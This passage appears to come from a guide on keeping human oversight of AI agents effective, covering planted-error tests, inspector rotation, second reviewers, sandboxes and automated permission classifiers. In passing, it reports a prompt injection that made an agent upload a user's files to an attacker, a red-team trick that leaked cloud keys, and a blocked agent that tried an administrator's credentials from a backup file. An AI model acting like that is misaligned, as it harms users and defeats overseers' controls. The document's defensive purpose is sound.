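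A company with many overseers may want to know who needs help, which is a different statistical problem. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the first half-year, the airport needed 93 false threats per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. It needed 357 for a reliability of 0.9, the level researchers prefer when a score has consequences for someone's job. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728, because most screeners scored so high that they were hard to tell apart. Ten planted errors are therefore too few to justify disciplining an overseer who misses three, since that score mostly reflects chance.

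### How to find the cause

If the operator's detection rate has clearly fallen, she can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time.

| Test | If attachment, fatigue, lost skill or familiarity is to blame | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the agent's name and prose (attachment) | She catches more errors | Her detection rate stays low |
| Shorten the queue (fatigue) | She catches more errors | Her detection rate stays low |
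| Have her do the task unaided (skill) | She does worse than in month one | She does as well as in month one |
| Give the same requests to a newcomer (familiarity) | The newcomer catches more errors | The newcomer catches as few or fewer |

To test for attachment, software could rewrite a random half of the agent's requests in a fixed form that lists only the action, the amount, the recipient and the evidence. If the operator catches more errors in that half, something about the way the agent presents itself was weakening her checks. That could be attachment, but the agent's name may also remind her of a good track record, or its confident wording may have misled her. Adding the track record to the fixed form would give her that information in both halves. If she still caught more errors with the fixed form, attachment and persuasive wording would be the most likely causes, and restoring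 the wording without the name could help separate them. If the fixed form makes no difference, her attachment to the agent's name and manner probably isn't the main problem. She might still recognise the agent from the work itself, so the test would be more convincing if she oversaw two agents.

An update that keeps the agent's name and manner helps separate the effect of trust from that of attachment. It makes the agent's track record a less reliable guide to its performance, but leaves what the overseer is fond of unchanged. If she catches more errors after learning of the update, trust was probably making her check less carefully.

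A tester can shorten the operator's queue to check whether the number of requests is lowering her scrutiny, but the share of planted errors has to stay constant, because people find common targets more easily than rare ones. If the queue drops from 200 requests a day to 40 and the tester still plants two errors a day, errors become five times as common, and the operator's detection rate could rise even if she had never been tired. Keeping the share constant makes the test take five times as long. Comparing her first 40 requests of the day with her last 40 is quicker. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. If the operator catches a larger share of errors with a shorter queue or early in the day, the cause could be tiredness, habituation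 or haste, all of which are reasons to send her fewer requests. If she doesn't improve in either case, the number of requests probably isn't the main cause.

The skill test might give the operator a code change without the agent's summary, ask her to find what is wrong with it, and allow her plenty of time. If she finds as many errors as she did in month one, she still has the skill but isn't using it in the queue. If she finds fewer, she needs practice, and rest and a plainer display won't be enough. The test requires a score from month one, which few people will have recorded. Skill does seem to matter. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners in the programming language caught 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable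 difference.

The newcomer should have similar skills and see the same requests under the same conditions. If the newcomer catches more errors, something in the operator's history with the agent, such as attachment, trust or habit, is probably lowering her detection rate. If both catch equally few, the errors may be hard to see, and the operator's decline may reflect harder tests. If the newcomer catches fewer, the operator's familiarity with the agent is probably helping her. A newcomer who knows the requests are part of a study may try unusually hard, so it helps to tell both people the same thing.

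These tests need many planted errors. Testing the effects of both the agent's presentation and the queue's length would take 120, with 30 in each of four conditions. If planted errors made up 1% of the operator's usual queue, that would take nearly three months. Her scrutiny could change during that time for other reasons, so the tester should switch between conditions in random order instead of finishing one before starting the next. The causes can also combine. A tired overseer may rely more on an agent she likes, in which case either a shorter queue or a plainer display would help.

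### What the tests do to the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to evaluate performance. In the European Union, for example, airport screeners who score too low on false threats have to take extra training, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. An operator who works for herself has no employer to evaluate her, but her records still show which errors she tends to miss, so she should keep those records out of the agent's memory.

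Mitchell and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people treat it as a target. An overseer judged by review time can leave a request open without reading it. One judged by how many planted errors she catches can refuse anything slightly odd, or learn to spot the tester's style. Counting how often she refuses sound requests guards against excessive refusals, and using realistic, varied errors makes the tester's style harder to spot.

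A test can also make an overseer more alert. In the programming experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a warning may sharpen attention only briefly. If an overseer has just learned that she missed a planted error, her next few decisions are a poor measure of her usual scrutiny. When the tests stop, her detection rate may fall below any rate the tester measured.

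The tests may also create a more dangerous habit. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who meet threats only as false images may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the system added no false image to it. In the same way, the operator might refuse a suspicious payment, learn that it wasn't a test, and decide that it must be legitimate. The message that a request is not a test should therefore tell her to investigate it, and never suggest that it is safe.

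The operator's hardest problem is that she has nobody else to plant the errors. If she writes them herself, she may recognise them, and she will tend to choose mistakes she already knows to look for. Even large organisations struggle to test themselves. Grover (2016) told the United States Senate in *Aviation Security* that, judging by an independent contractor's results, the Transportation Security Administration had probably overstated its airport screeners' performance in its own covert tests. The operator could write a hundred errors and have software release a few at random over the following year, by which time she may have forgotten most of them, but this wouldn't test her on mistakes that had never occurred to her.

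## Rotation, second reviewers and enforced absence

An operator who can't test herself can ask someone else to look. Institutions whose staff watch the same party for years have long taken similar precautions. Some replace the watcher after a set time, and others add a second watcher or send the first away for a few weeks.

### Florida's returning inspectors

The most detailed evidence on replacing an overseer comes from restaurant inspections. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) studied 426,831 unannounced hygiene inspections of 60,976 Florida restaurants, using state records from 2003 to 2010. The 358 inspectors checked for 55 possible violations. The same inspector typically visited a restaurant three or four times, about six months apart, before a new one arrived. In 27% of the inspections, the inspector was new to the restaurant.

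New inspectors reported an average of 9.36 violations, 27% more than the 7.38 reported by returning inspectors. Each time the inspector changed, the count jumped on the new inspector's first visit and dropped sharply on the second. Critical violations fell by about 0.29 per inspection, or 18% of the average, between an inspector's first and second visits, but by only 0.013 between the second and third.

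Jin and Lee consider regulatory capture, in which inspectors come to serve the businesses they inspect, unlikely because a restaurant had little to gain from it. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, and the average fine was $861. A separate branch of the agency set the fine, and the restaurant could appeal. An owner willing to bribe an inspector would also have had reason to do so on the first visit.

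The gap remained when Jin and Lee tested in two ways whether it arose because the state sent new inspectors to the dirtiest restaurants. New inspectors often arrived because a colleague in the district had retired or the state had hired someone, so Jin and Lee first used those events to isolate changes of inspector that had nothing to do with the restaurant. They also compared inspections that had been equally likely to get a new inspector.

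That left two explanations. Restaurants may adapt to their inspector. If she cares about bathrooms, they keep the bathrooms clean, and a successor who cares about food temperature finds warm refrigerators. Inspectors may also pay less attention after the first visit. A newcomer doesn't know where the problems are, so she looks everywhere, but when she returns she concentrates on the places where she found something last time.

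To separate the effect of attention from that of strictness, Jin and Lee estimated each inspector's strictness from her record across all restaurants, then tested whether newcomers found more violations when they were stricter than their predecessors. With strictness accounted for, a new inspector still reported 13 to 18% more violations than the previous inspector would have on a second visit. Jin and Lee attribute the remaining difference to attention, which would explain 48 to 67% of the original gap.

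The paper presents adaptation as the other main explanation, but its direct estimates of the effect are small. A new inspector who was 65% stricter than her predecessor about critical violations found only 1.9% more of them than she would have if the restaurant had been expecting her. For the least serious violations, the effect was in the opposite direction.

The study counts the violations that inspectors reported, and the actual number is unknown. Some newcomers may have been overzealous. Returning inspectors may also have been right to skip places that were clean last time, and Jin and Lee don't try to separate justified skipping from bias. They cite a study of factory audits in global supply chains in which auditors also reported more violations at sites they hadn't audited before.

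### Familiarity without affection

The sharpest drop in reported violations came after a single visit half a year earlier, which gave the inspector little time to grow fond of the restaurant owner. If fondness were the main cause, reported violations should have kept falling as the two got to know each other, but each further visit lowered them by only 0.7 to 1.8%. Jin and Lee's results suggest that familiarity can lower scrutiny without affection, although they had no data on how inspectors felt, and some inspectors may have found it awkward to cite a person they had already met.

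The booking-software operator may therefore have become less attentive in her first days with the agent, before she felt any attachment to it. If the agent's notes record what she tends to question, it may also have adapted to her, as restaurants did to their inspectors.

The best remedy depends on why scrutiny declines. If the operator's attention drops after her first look, she needs new reviewers often, and it makes little difference whether she has overseen the agent for six months or two years. A limit on how long one person oversees the same agent would help more if scrutiny declines because attachment slowly grows.

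Jin and Lee also simulated two reforms. Assigning inspectors at random within each district would have made more than 80% of inspections first visits and raised the number of reported violations by 11 to 18%. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one would have produced an increase 12 to 17 times as large. That second estimate depends heavily on the statistical model, and the strictest inspector may have reported trivial violations. Still, it suggests that an operator choosing a second reviewer should care more about how strict the reviewer is than about how new they are to the work.

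### Inspectors stationed at nuclear plants

Resident inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) work at the same plant every day, whereas Florida's inspectors visited a restaurant about twice a year. The NRC has worried about its resident inspectors' objectivity since it began the program in 1978. According to its 2022 fact sheet, *Resident Inspector Program*, the agency discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff. Each plant has at least two resident inspectors.

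The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Reactor Facilities* (2005) required every resident inspector to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. A manager had to accompany each inspector at least once a year and write an annual assessment of the inspector's objectivity. The current rules for fuel plants, in the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), keep the annual week at another site and add that inspectors shouldn't normally return to a plant they have left. They also require at least 50 hours of inspection a year on nights, weekends or holidays, at times the plant can't predict.

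The best-known rule limits how long an inspector may stay at one site. The agency has changed its mind about this limit repeatedly.

| Year of change | Longest stay at one site | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Moving was expensive and many inspectors left |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Forced moves could drive out experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | To protect objectivity and get a fresh look |
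| 1997 | 7 years | To save on moving costs |
| 2025 | 10 years | Posts were hard to fill |

Most of the earlier history comes from Callan (1997), *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, a paper by the agency's staff for its commissioners. The latest change addressed "continued difficulty in staffing" and followed a vote that Safford (2025) recorded in *Staff Requirements* on September 16, 2025. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) also supported the extension because compulsory moves made the posts hard to fill and keep filled.

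### What the agency knows about tenure and objectivity

There is little evidence on whether long stays harm objectivity. Callan wrote that the five-year limit "appears to have contributed" to objectivity but gave no measurement. In 1983 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, took nearly the opposite view. Its report, *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors*, said that the NRC had not found lost objectivity to be a significant problem, but acknowledged that the methods of testing for it were limited. Canada had kept two inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and its regulator knew of no potential cases of lost objectivity.

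For the 2025 decision, the staff compared the program with those of other agencies. NRC's *Benchmarking* concludes that none of those agencies worried about their employees' objectivity. Most of the Department of Energy's site representatives stay at one facility for their whole career. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board dropped its limits in 2022, after judging that objectivity was not a concern "when weighed against maintaining positions staffed". The agencies may be unworried because they never looked for a problem, and the comparison contains no data on what long-serving inspectors missed.

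The staff also argued that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity from longer stays, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025). This is weaker than claiming that no loss would occur, and it relies heavily on managers noticing. But an inspector probably works more carefully on the day her manager comes along. The agency could test the claim much as Jin and Lee did, by comparing what inspectors report before and after a new inspector takes over a site.

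If nuclear inspectors lose attention as restaurant inspectors do, most of the loss comes long before the seventh year, and raising the limit to ten years would change little. The week at another site would then matter more, but inspectors can easily miss it. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that the agency got its lowest rating, red, on a measure called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience". Aird blames the government shutdown late in 2025 and expects a recovery in 2026.

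Moving people also means losing knowledge. Inspectors told GAO that they needed one to two years to learn a plant. Some added that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in faults that had seemed isolated, and that these patterns pointed to deeper problems. GAO therefore preferred milder measures, such as changing supervisors every three years or sending inspectors to another plant for two weeks. To explain the value of such visits, one inspector asked about plant cleanliness, "how 'clean' is 'clean'?" An inspector who has seen only one plant has nothing to compare it with.

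The operator has the same difficulty, since she has seen only one agent's work. She could spend a day each year reviewing the log of another small firm's agent while that firm's owner reviews her agent's log. At the $60 an hour used for her time, the day costs her $480. The ban on socialising is harder to copy, because she has to talk to her agent all day. An outside reviewer can follow the ban by reading the agent's records and never chatting with the agent.

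GAO's report also reproduces the agency's list of signs that an inspector may be losing objectivity, such as passing on the plant's account without checking it or reacting defensively to criticism of the plant. Under the guidance, supervisors should look for patterns instead of single events. A friend could look for the same signs in the operator. If she keeps explaining away the agent's mistakes before anyone has asked about them, she may need help checking its work.

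### New partners for old clients

Company auditors face a similar problem, made harder because the client pays them. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must leave that audit after five years and stay off it for another five. The European Union allows partners seven years before they must rotate. The audit firm and much of the team can stay, so some knowledge of the client remains.

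Studies disagree on whether rotating audit partners improves audits. *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (Carey and Simnett, 2006) examined Australian companies from a time when partners didn't have to rotate. Partners who had served a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail. But their clients' accounts didn't show more unusual accruals (income or costs booked before any cash moves), a common measure of manipulation.

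Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, used a more direct measure, the corrections that Chinese auditors required before a company published its accounts. Auditors required corrections more often in the new partner's first year and also in the departing partner's last year, perhaps because the departing partner knew a successor would soon go through the same books.

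Other studies find that rotation brings no gain, or a loss. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used data from the American audit regulator and found no evidence that audit quality declined as partners stayed longer, and little sign that it improved when a new partner took over. Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, found that American companies' financial reporting was worse in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two. A new partner who doesn't yet know the business may miss problems the old one would have caught.

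The Chinese study comes closest to counting errors caught, so it deserves somewhat more weight on whether a new reviewer finds more of them. But it covers one country, and the American results show that the gain can disappear when a new partner has a lot to learn. An overseer's tasks probably also differ in how much a newcomer must learn. She can check an invoice against a bank statement on her first day, but she may need months to judge a change to the booking software's database.

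In a company with several agents, two overseers could swap every few months, or whenever one of them starts missing more planted errors. Before swapping, each should spend a few days working alongside the other. The operator has nobody to swap with permanently, but she can use the effect that Lennox and colleagues found in the departing partner's last year. If she knows someone will go through her approvals in March, she may start checking more carefully in February.

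### Two weeks away from the bank

Banks require employees to take time away mainly to uncover fraud. In 1996, the Federal Reserve advised banks to keep employees in sensitive positions away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks each year, with someone else doing their daily work. Most embezzlement has to be concealed continually. A clerk who has hidden a missing deposit has to keep moving money to disguise the shortfall, and within two weeks a customer's query or an unmatched transaction is likely to reach a colleague. The absence has to be complete, because a clerk who can log in remotely can keep the fraud going.

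This is supervisory guidance, not law, and there is little rigorous evidence of how much fraud it prevents. Surveys by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners find smaller losses in organisations that rotate jobs or require vacations, but those organisations probably have better controls in general, so these policies may explain only part of the difference.

A fortnight's absence could reveal everything the operator and the agent have come to treat as normal, even though she isn't hiding anything from herself. Suppose the agent still gives one customer a discount that ended in the spring. She approves the invoice each month because it looks like last month's. A colleague who takes over the queue has never seen that invoice and may ask where the discount comes from. Some of these questions will have good answers that nobody wrote down, and finding those is useful too.

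For the test to work, the software should send every approval request to the colleague and block the operator's own approvals. She should give the colleague her written limits without mentioning her habits, such as always approving the hosting bill. The fortnight should include the end of a month, when most of the invoices go out.

The colleague would review 2,000 requests over ten working days. At two minutes each, that takes about 67 hours, or $4,000 at $60 an hour. A day of handover for both people adds $960, and the operator saves about $1,000 of her own reviewing time, so the net cost is about $4,000. It would be lower if the agent postponed work that can wait. The colleague would also refuse some sound requests out of ignorance, which would add $200 if it happened to 5% of requests at $2 each.

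A two-week absence is too short to reveal much about rare dangers, since only two of the requests that could lose her $50,000 would arrive in that time. It is better at exposing routine errors, which recur often enough for a newcomer to encounter them.

### When two checks are better than one

A second reviewer can cover the rare requests all year. Suppose the operator and a colleague each catch 80% of errors. If their misses are independent, so one person's miss makes the other's no more likely, both will miss only 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2).

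Misses are seldom fully independent, because some errors are hard for everyone. Say that each reviewer catches 95% of the easy half of the errors and 65% of the hard half. Each still catches 80% overall, but together they miss

(0.05² + 0.35²)/2 ≈ 6.3%

of the errors. Sharing a source is worse. If both people read the agent's summary and the summary leaves out the new account number, neither has a chance of noticing it.

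Each reviewer may also relax because the other is there. The operator thinks her colleague will catch what she misses, and the colleague sees that the operator, who knows the agent best, has already approved the work. Two reviewers who each catch 55% of errors together miss about 20%, the same as one careful person working alone. If each catches less than 55%, the pair misses more than that one person would and takes twice the reviewer time.

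A second check can easily lose its independence. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving medicines to children in an Australian hospital. The rules required two nurses to check 3,563 of the doses. In 3,296 cases, one nurse gave the other information that could influence her check, such as the expected dose, and only 36 checks were independent. The required double checks had no detectable effect on errors, but too few were independent to show whether independent checks would have worked.

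Adding a second person doesn't always correct excessive trust in a machine. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues had people monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid, alone or in pairs. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss problems the aid failed to report, and to follow its wrong advice when other instruments contradicted it.

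A second check therefore needs some protection. The reviewers should each look at the original invoice or code, and record a decision before they see the other's. If they disagree, the agent waits. It also helps if they use different sources, so that one compares the account number with last month's bank statement while the other calls the supplier. (An AI system can be the second reviewer too, provided it doesn't share the agent's blind spots.)

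### The European two-person rule

The European Union's AI Act requires two people to check an AI system's output in one narrow case. Article 14 obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and it names automation bias as a risk. Its fifth paragraph covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

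The rule doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for this class of high-risk system to December 2, 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Whether the rule helps will depend on how "separately" is interpreted in practice. The Act's preamble suggests that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough. But two people could click a few seconds apart without checking independently, as in the hospital's double check, and the log would still record two verifications.

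The operator's agent doesn't identify faces, so the rule wouldn't apply to her, but she could copy it for the requests that could lose her $50,000. About 52 of these arrive each year. If a second person charges $100 an hour and spends ten minutes on each, the checks would cost about $870 a year, or $17 a request. If the two reviewers miss errors independently, the second check raises the share of errors caught from 80% to 96%, so it is worth the cost as long as the agent gets more than about one in 480 of these requests wrong. After 26 correct ones, she still estimated the error rate at one in 28. The main drawback is that a payment might wait until the next morning. Having a second person check all 200 daily requests would cost more than $600 a day, far more than the agent saves her.

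### A day each quarter with the raw logs

For everything else, the operator could hire an outside reviewer for one day each quarter. The reviewer would compare the raw logs, which record every command the agent ran, every file it changed and every message it sent, with the bank statements, and should read the agent's summaries last. This also comes closer to following the advice of Mitchell and colleagues that nobody who benefits from an output should approve it, though here the review comes after the approval.

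The agent makes about 13,000 requests in a quarter, too many for one reviewer to read in eight hours. Thirteen of them could each lose her $50,000, and reviewing those at ten minutes each takes a little over two hours. The rest of the day is enough for about 175 ordinary requests at two minutes each, which the reviewer should draw at random. If 1% of the requests that the operator approved contain an error and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the sample, there is still about a one-in-four chance of finding none, so a day without findings is mildly reassuring at best.

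At $100 an hour, four days of review a year cost $3,200. The reviews are worth that if they lower the yearly chance of a $50,000 loss by 6.4 percentage points, or catch 16 errors of $200 each while she can still put them right. The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because on average more than six weeks pass between an error and the next review. She can still correct a wrong price or bad code by then, but she probably can't recover a payment to a thief. The reviewer will also see her customers' letters and bills, so she needs a confidentiality agreement and perhaps her customers' permission.

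The outside reviewer becomes familiar with the agent too. Florida's inspectors reported much less on their second visit, which is a reason to hire someone new each quarter. But a new reviewer could miss the deeper patterns, which GAO's nuclear inspectors saw only after a couple of years. The operator could keep one reviewer for a year or two and require a new random sample at each visit, so that the reviewer can't check only the areas where the last visit found something.

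## Checks that work when there is only one overseer

Between an outside reviewer's visits, the operator still makes about 200 decisions a day alone, and she may be tired, rushed or fond of the agent. Mitchell and colleagues point out that some safeguards, such as breaks and planted errors, don't depend on the overseer's judgement in the moment, so they keep working as that judgement declines. A solo overseer has reason to set up these safeguards first and save her attention for what they can't cover.

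### Limits the agent can't exceed

The operator doesn't need to monitor a limit if something other than the agent enforces it. Her bank can refuse any payment above $200 from the agent's card, and any total above $500 a day, so that the agent can't split a large bill into small payments. Her database can let the agent read and add records but not delete them.

A cap also makes it reasonable to skip some reviews. If one payment in 100 is wrong and none can exceed $200, a $2 review that catches 80% of errors saves at most $1.60 on average. Without the cap, an unusual payment in the same category could cost her far more than that average suggests.

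For code, the equivalent is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can work freely. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the one in Claude Code. The operating system lets the agent and any script it starts change files only in the agent's working folder and connect only to approved servers. Both limits are needed because an agent with free network access could send private login keys to a stranger, and one with free access to files could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

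Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The same reduction would cut the operator's requests from 200 a day to 32. Her reduction would probably be smaller, because letters and payments have to leave the sandbox to be useful.

The 84% refers to prompts, not accidents, and sandboxes can leak data. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, needs access to Anthropic's servers to function. In one reported attack, a malicious file in a user's folder led the agent to upload other files to those servers, into the attacker's account. An agent allowed to reach an address can therefore use everything that address offers. If the operator's agent needs her bank statements, she should give it a login that can't make transfers.

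Fixed limits can also reduce the damage from the overseer's own mistakes. In an Anthropic exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included a request to send out the employee's cloud login keys. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so a check on what the user wanted would not have detected a problem. Only blocking access to the file containing the keys or blocking the network connection would have prevented the leak.

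Undoing an action afterwards is less reliable. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that shows an agent which files each command changed and lets the agent reverse the changes. In 102 tasks where an ordinary-looking tool destroyed a file, the agent reversed something in 66, but 35% of the tasks still ended in harm. Sending a password off the computer can't be undone. It is safer for the operator to delay actions, for example by having the mail server hold each message for an hour before sending it.

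### Instructions and stopping rules

An instruction to the agent is weaker than any of these limits. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that software projects write into CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. Based on a classifier's labels, Claude Code's built-in controls could cover an estimated 16.6% of the rules, and human reviewers' labels supported a lower figure. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which permission settings don't check.

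Agents usually obey such instructions. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents without an enforced barrier did what they had been told not to do in 4 of 60 runs. Where a barrier existed, it blocked one agent seven times. That agent reported that it had tried several credentials, including an administrator's from a backup file.

The operator can write stopping rules for decisions that can't be left to software. A useful rule specifies a trigger, an action and what has to happen before the agent resumes. For example, her rule might be to suspend the agent's access to money, mail and code whenever a payment goes to an unverified account, and to restore it only after she has called the recipient on a number she found herself.

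Another rule could apply to her own checking. If she misses eight or more of the 20 errors planted in a month, a colleague reviews part of her queue the next month. An overseer who catches 80% of planted errors on average would miss eight or more in about 3% of months, and one who catches 55% would do so in about 75%. Even the more careful overseer has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so the consequence should be mild.

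The best time to write these rules is before the agent starts work, when the operator has no shared history to protect and no hours of corrections to lose. With a rule in place, she later only has to ask whether she had verified the account, and if she ignores the answer, she knows she is making an exception. Otherwise she would have to decide whether one odd payment justifies a week without help, and her fondness for the agent could easily sway that decision. This reasoning is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on the overseers of AI agents. The operator also knows least about the agent on the first day, so some early rules will be bad.

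### How limits loosen

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, analysed 21 deployed agent systems, 16 of which let users set boundaries, and found that clicks on "always allow" keep widening those boundaries and nothing narrows them again. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let its coding agent run every command that begins with "python", so a single permission covers almost any program someone might write in that language.

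Software can also loosen limits by itself. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype that uses a user's approvals to infer how much supervision the user wants. A simulated user who approved 95% of requests no longer had to approve low-risk plans, although signs of serious risk still brought the check back. A tired overseer could approve as many requests as a satisfied one, and the software would then reduce her supervision of the AI when more is needed.

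A good track record can justify relaxing some limits, but the operator can make loosening slower than tightening. A stricter limit could take effect at once and a looser one after two days, when she is no longer in a hurry to finish the job that prompted it. Exceptions could expire after 30 days. If she grants two a week, about nine will be in force at any time, whereas permanent ones would add up to 104 by the end of the year.

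She should also store the settings where neither the agent nor other people's files can change them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings file can't turn on auto mode, which replaces most of the user's approvals with automated ones.

### What an automated reviewer reads

Auto mode allows read-only actions and edits inside the project folder. It sends most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, to a classifier, which is a separate AI model that allows or blocks them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps and make it the default for new sessions there.

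The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's prose. Anthropic withholds the prose because an agent might argue that an action is safe or that the user has implicitly approved it, and the classifier might believe the argument. Anthropic also withholds tool results, which may contain hostile instructions from a web page or file. The classifier did worse when it received both. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages too, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

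This separation is useful when the overseer is attached to the agent, because the classifier evaluates only the agent's action, not the reasons she reads in a familiar voice.

The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. A slower second stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions let through (of 52) |
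|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With both stages, the operator would see less than one false alarm in 200 requests. The filter alone would give her 17 false alarms a day. That is too many for routine work, but using the filter alone might be worthwhile for the few requests that could cost her $50,000. The 17% figure is also imprecise because it represents only about nine actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

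In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent, such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Six months of approvals would provide plenty of such evidence, which is a reason to keep the operator's history from an automated reviewer.

Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip approvals, but arguably worse for anyone who checks every action carefully. Few people seem to keep that up for long. In Anthropic's coding study, auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers caught 13.6%.

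Ambiguous instructions are much harder for the classifier. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks such as cancelling a user's old jobs on a shared computer, where other people's jobs had similar names. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions. Many of these were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier never received, but it also allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did receive. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with the 17%, because they built the tasks to test the boundary of what the user had authorised. The operator's instruction to "refund the customers affected by Tuesday's failure" is similarly ambiguous, and she would get more protection by listing the customers.

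### Trying a command before approving it

Neither a person nor a classifier can predict what a script will do from the command alone. The same clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. A reviewing model then receives a short list of the effects, and Caper keeps the result only if the model approves.

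When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on a general benchmark, and from 62.7% to 6.9% on tasks where an ordinary-looking tool destroyed a file. Observing a command's effects also reduced false alarms. A reviewing model that had to predict the effects from the code blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands that matched the dangerous ones, compared with 1.0% when it had the actual effects.

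The tests included no attacker who knew about Caper and tried to evade it. The method also suits code better than letters or payments, because the operator can't try those out in isolation. A preview that lists the recipient, the attachments and the new account balance would give her some of the information that a trial run would.

### A fresh AI reviewer

The operator can set up a simpler reviewer herself by opening a new session of an AI system that has no memory of her or the agent. She gives it the request, the original invoice or contract, and her written limits, but not the agent's name, notes or explanation. The AI agents in *Trust Between AI Agents* sharply cut their checks on teammates with a good record. A reviewer with no memory has no such record to make it check less, and no saved notes to make it agree with her.

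The reviewer also lacks useful knowledge. For example, it may flag a correct invoice as wrong because it doesn't know that the customer negotiated a discount by phone. The operator can reduce such false alarms by adding the facts to a document she maintains, rather than by giving the reviewer the agent's notes.

How many false alarms to accept depends on the stakes. OpenAI tuned a code-reviewing agent to miss somewhat more errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers have to spend time on every warning. That makes sense when a mistake might lose $200. But if only one in 1,000 warnings about $50,000 requests is right, checking each warning still prevents $50 of loss on average, well above the $2 the overseer spends on the check.

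A fresh session doesn't guarantee an independent opinion, because the reviewer may have learned the same mistakes as the agent. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which used Claude models to assess reviews by other Claude models, acknowledges that AI evaluators can favour outputs like their own.

Repeating the review may not help much either. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), eight AI readings of the same code together caught 33 of 110 defects (30%). Eight independent readers who each caught a tenth of the defects would have found 57% between them, so the AI readings must each have caught very little or largely found the same defects. Telling the AI to look for whatever the visible tests didn't cover raised the total to 67, but also raised the false alarm rate on correct code by 20.7 percentage points.

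A reviewing model from another company may miss different errors, but giving the reviewer different evidence probably matters more, as it does with two human reviewers. For large payments, the reviewer should get the bank's records as well as the invoice.

### Making the person think first

Some requests will still reach the operator, and the way they are presented can make careful checking easier. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having overseers record their own view before they see the agent's. For a refund request, she could first write down how much she thinks the customer should get. If the agent proposes a different amount, she has to explain the difference.

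They also suggest reviewing related actions together. If 12 refunds appear in one table in the afternoon, she can easily spot that two are for the same customer. A single button for approving all 12 would undo much of the benefit, so she should decide on each one.

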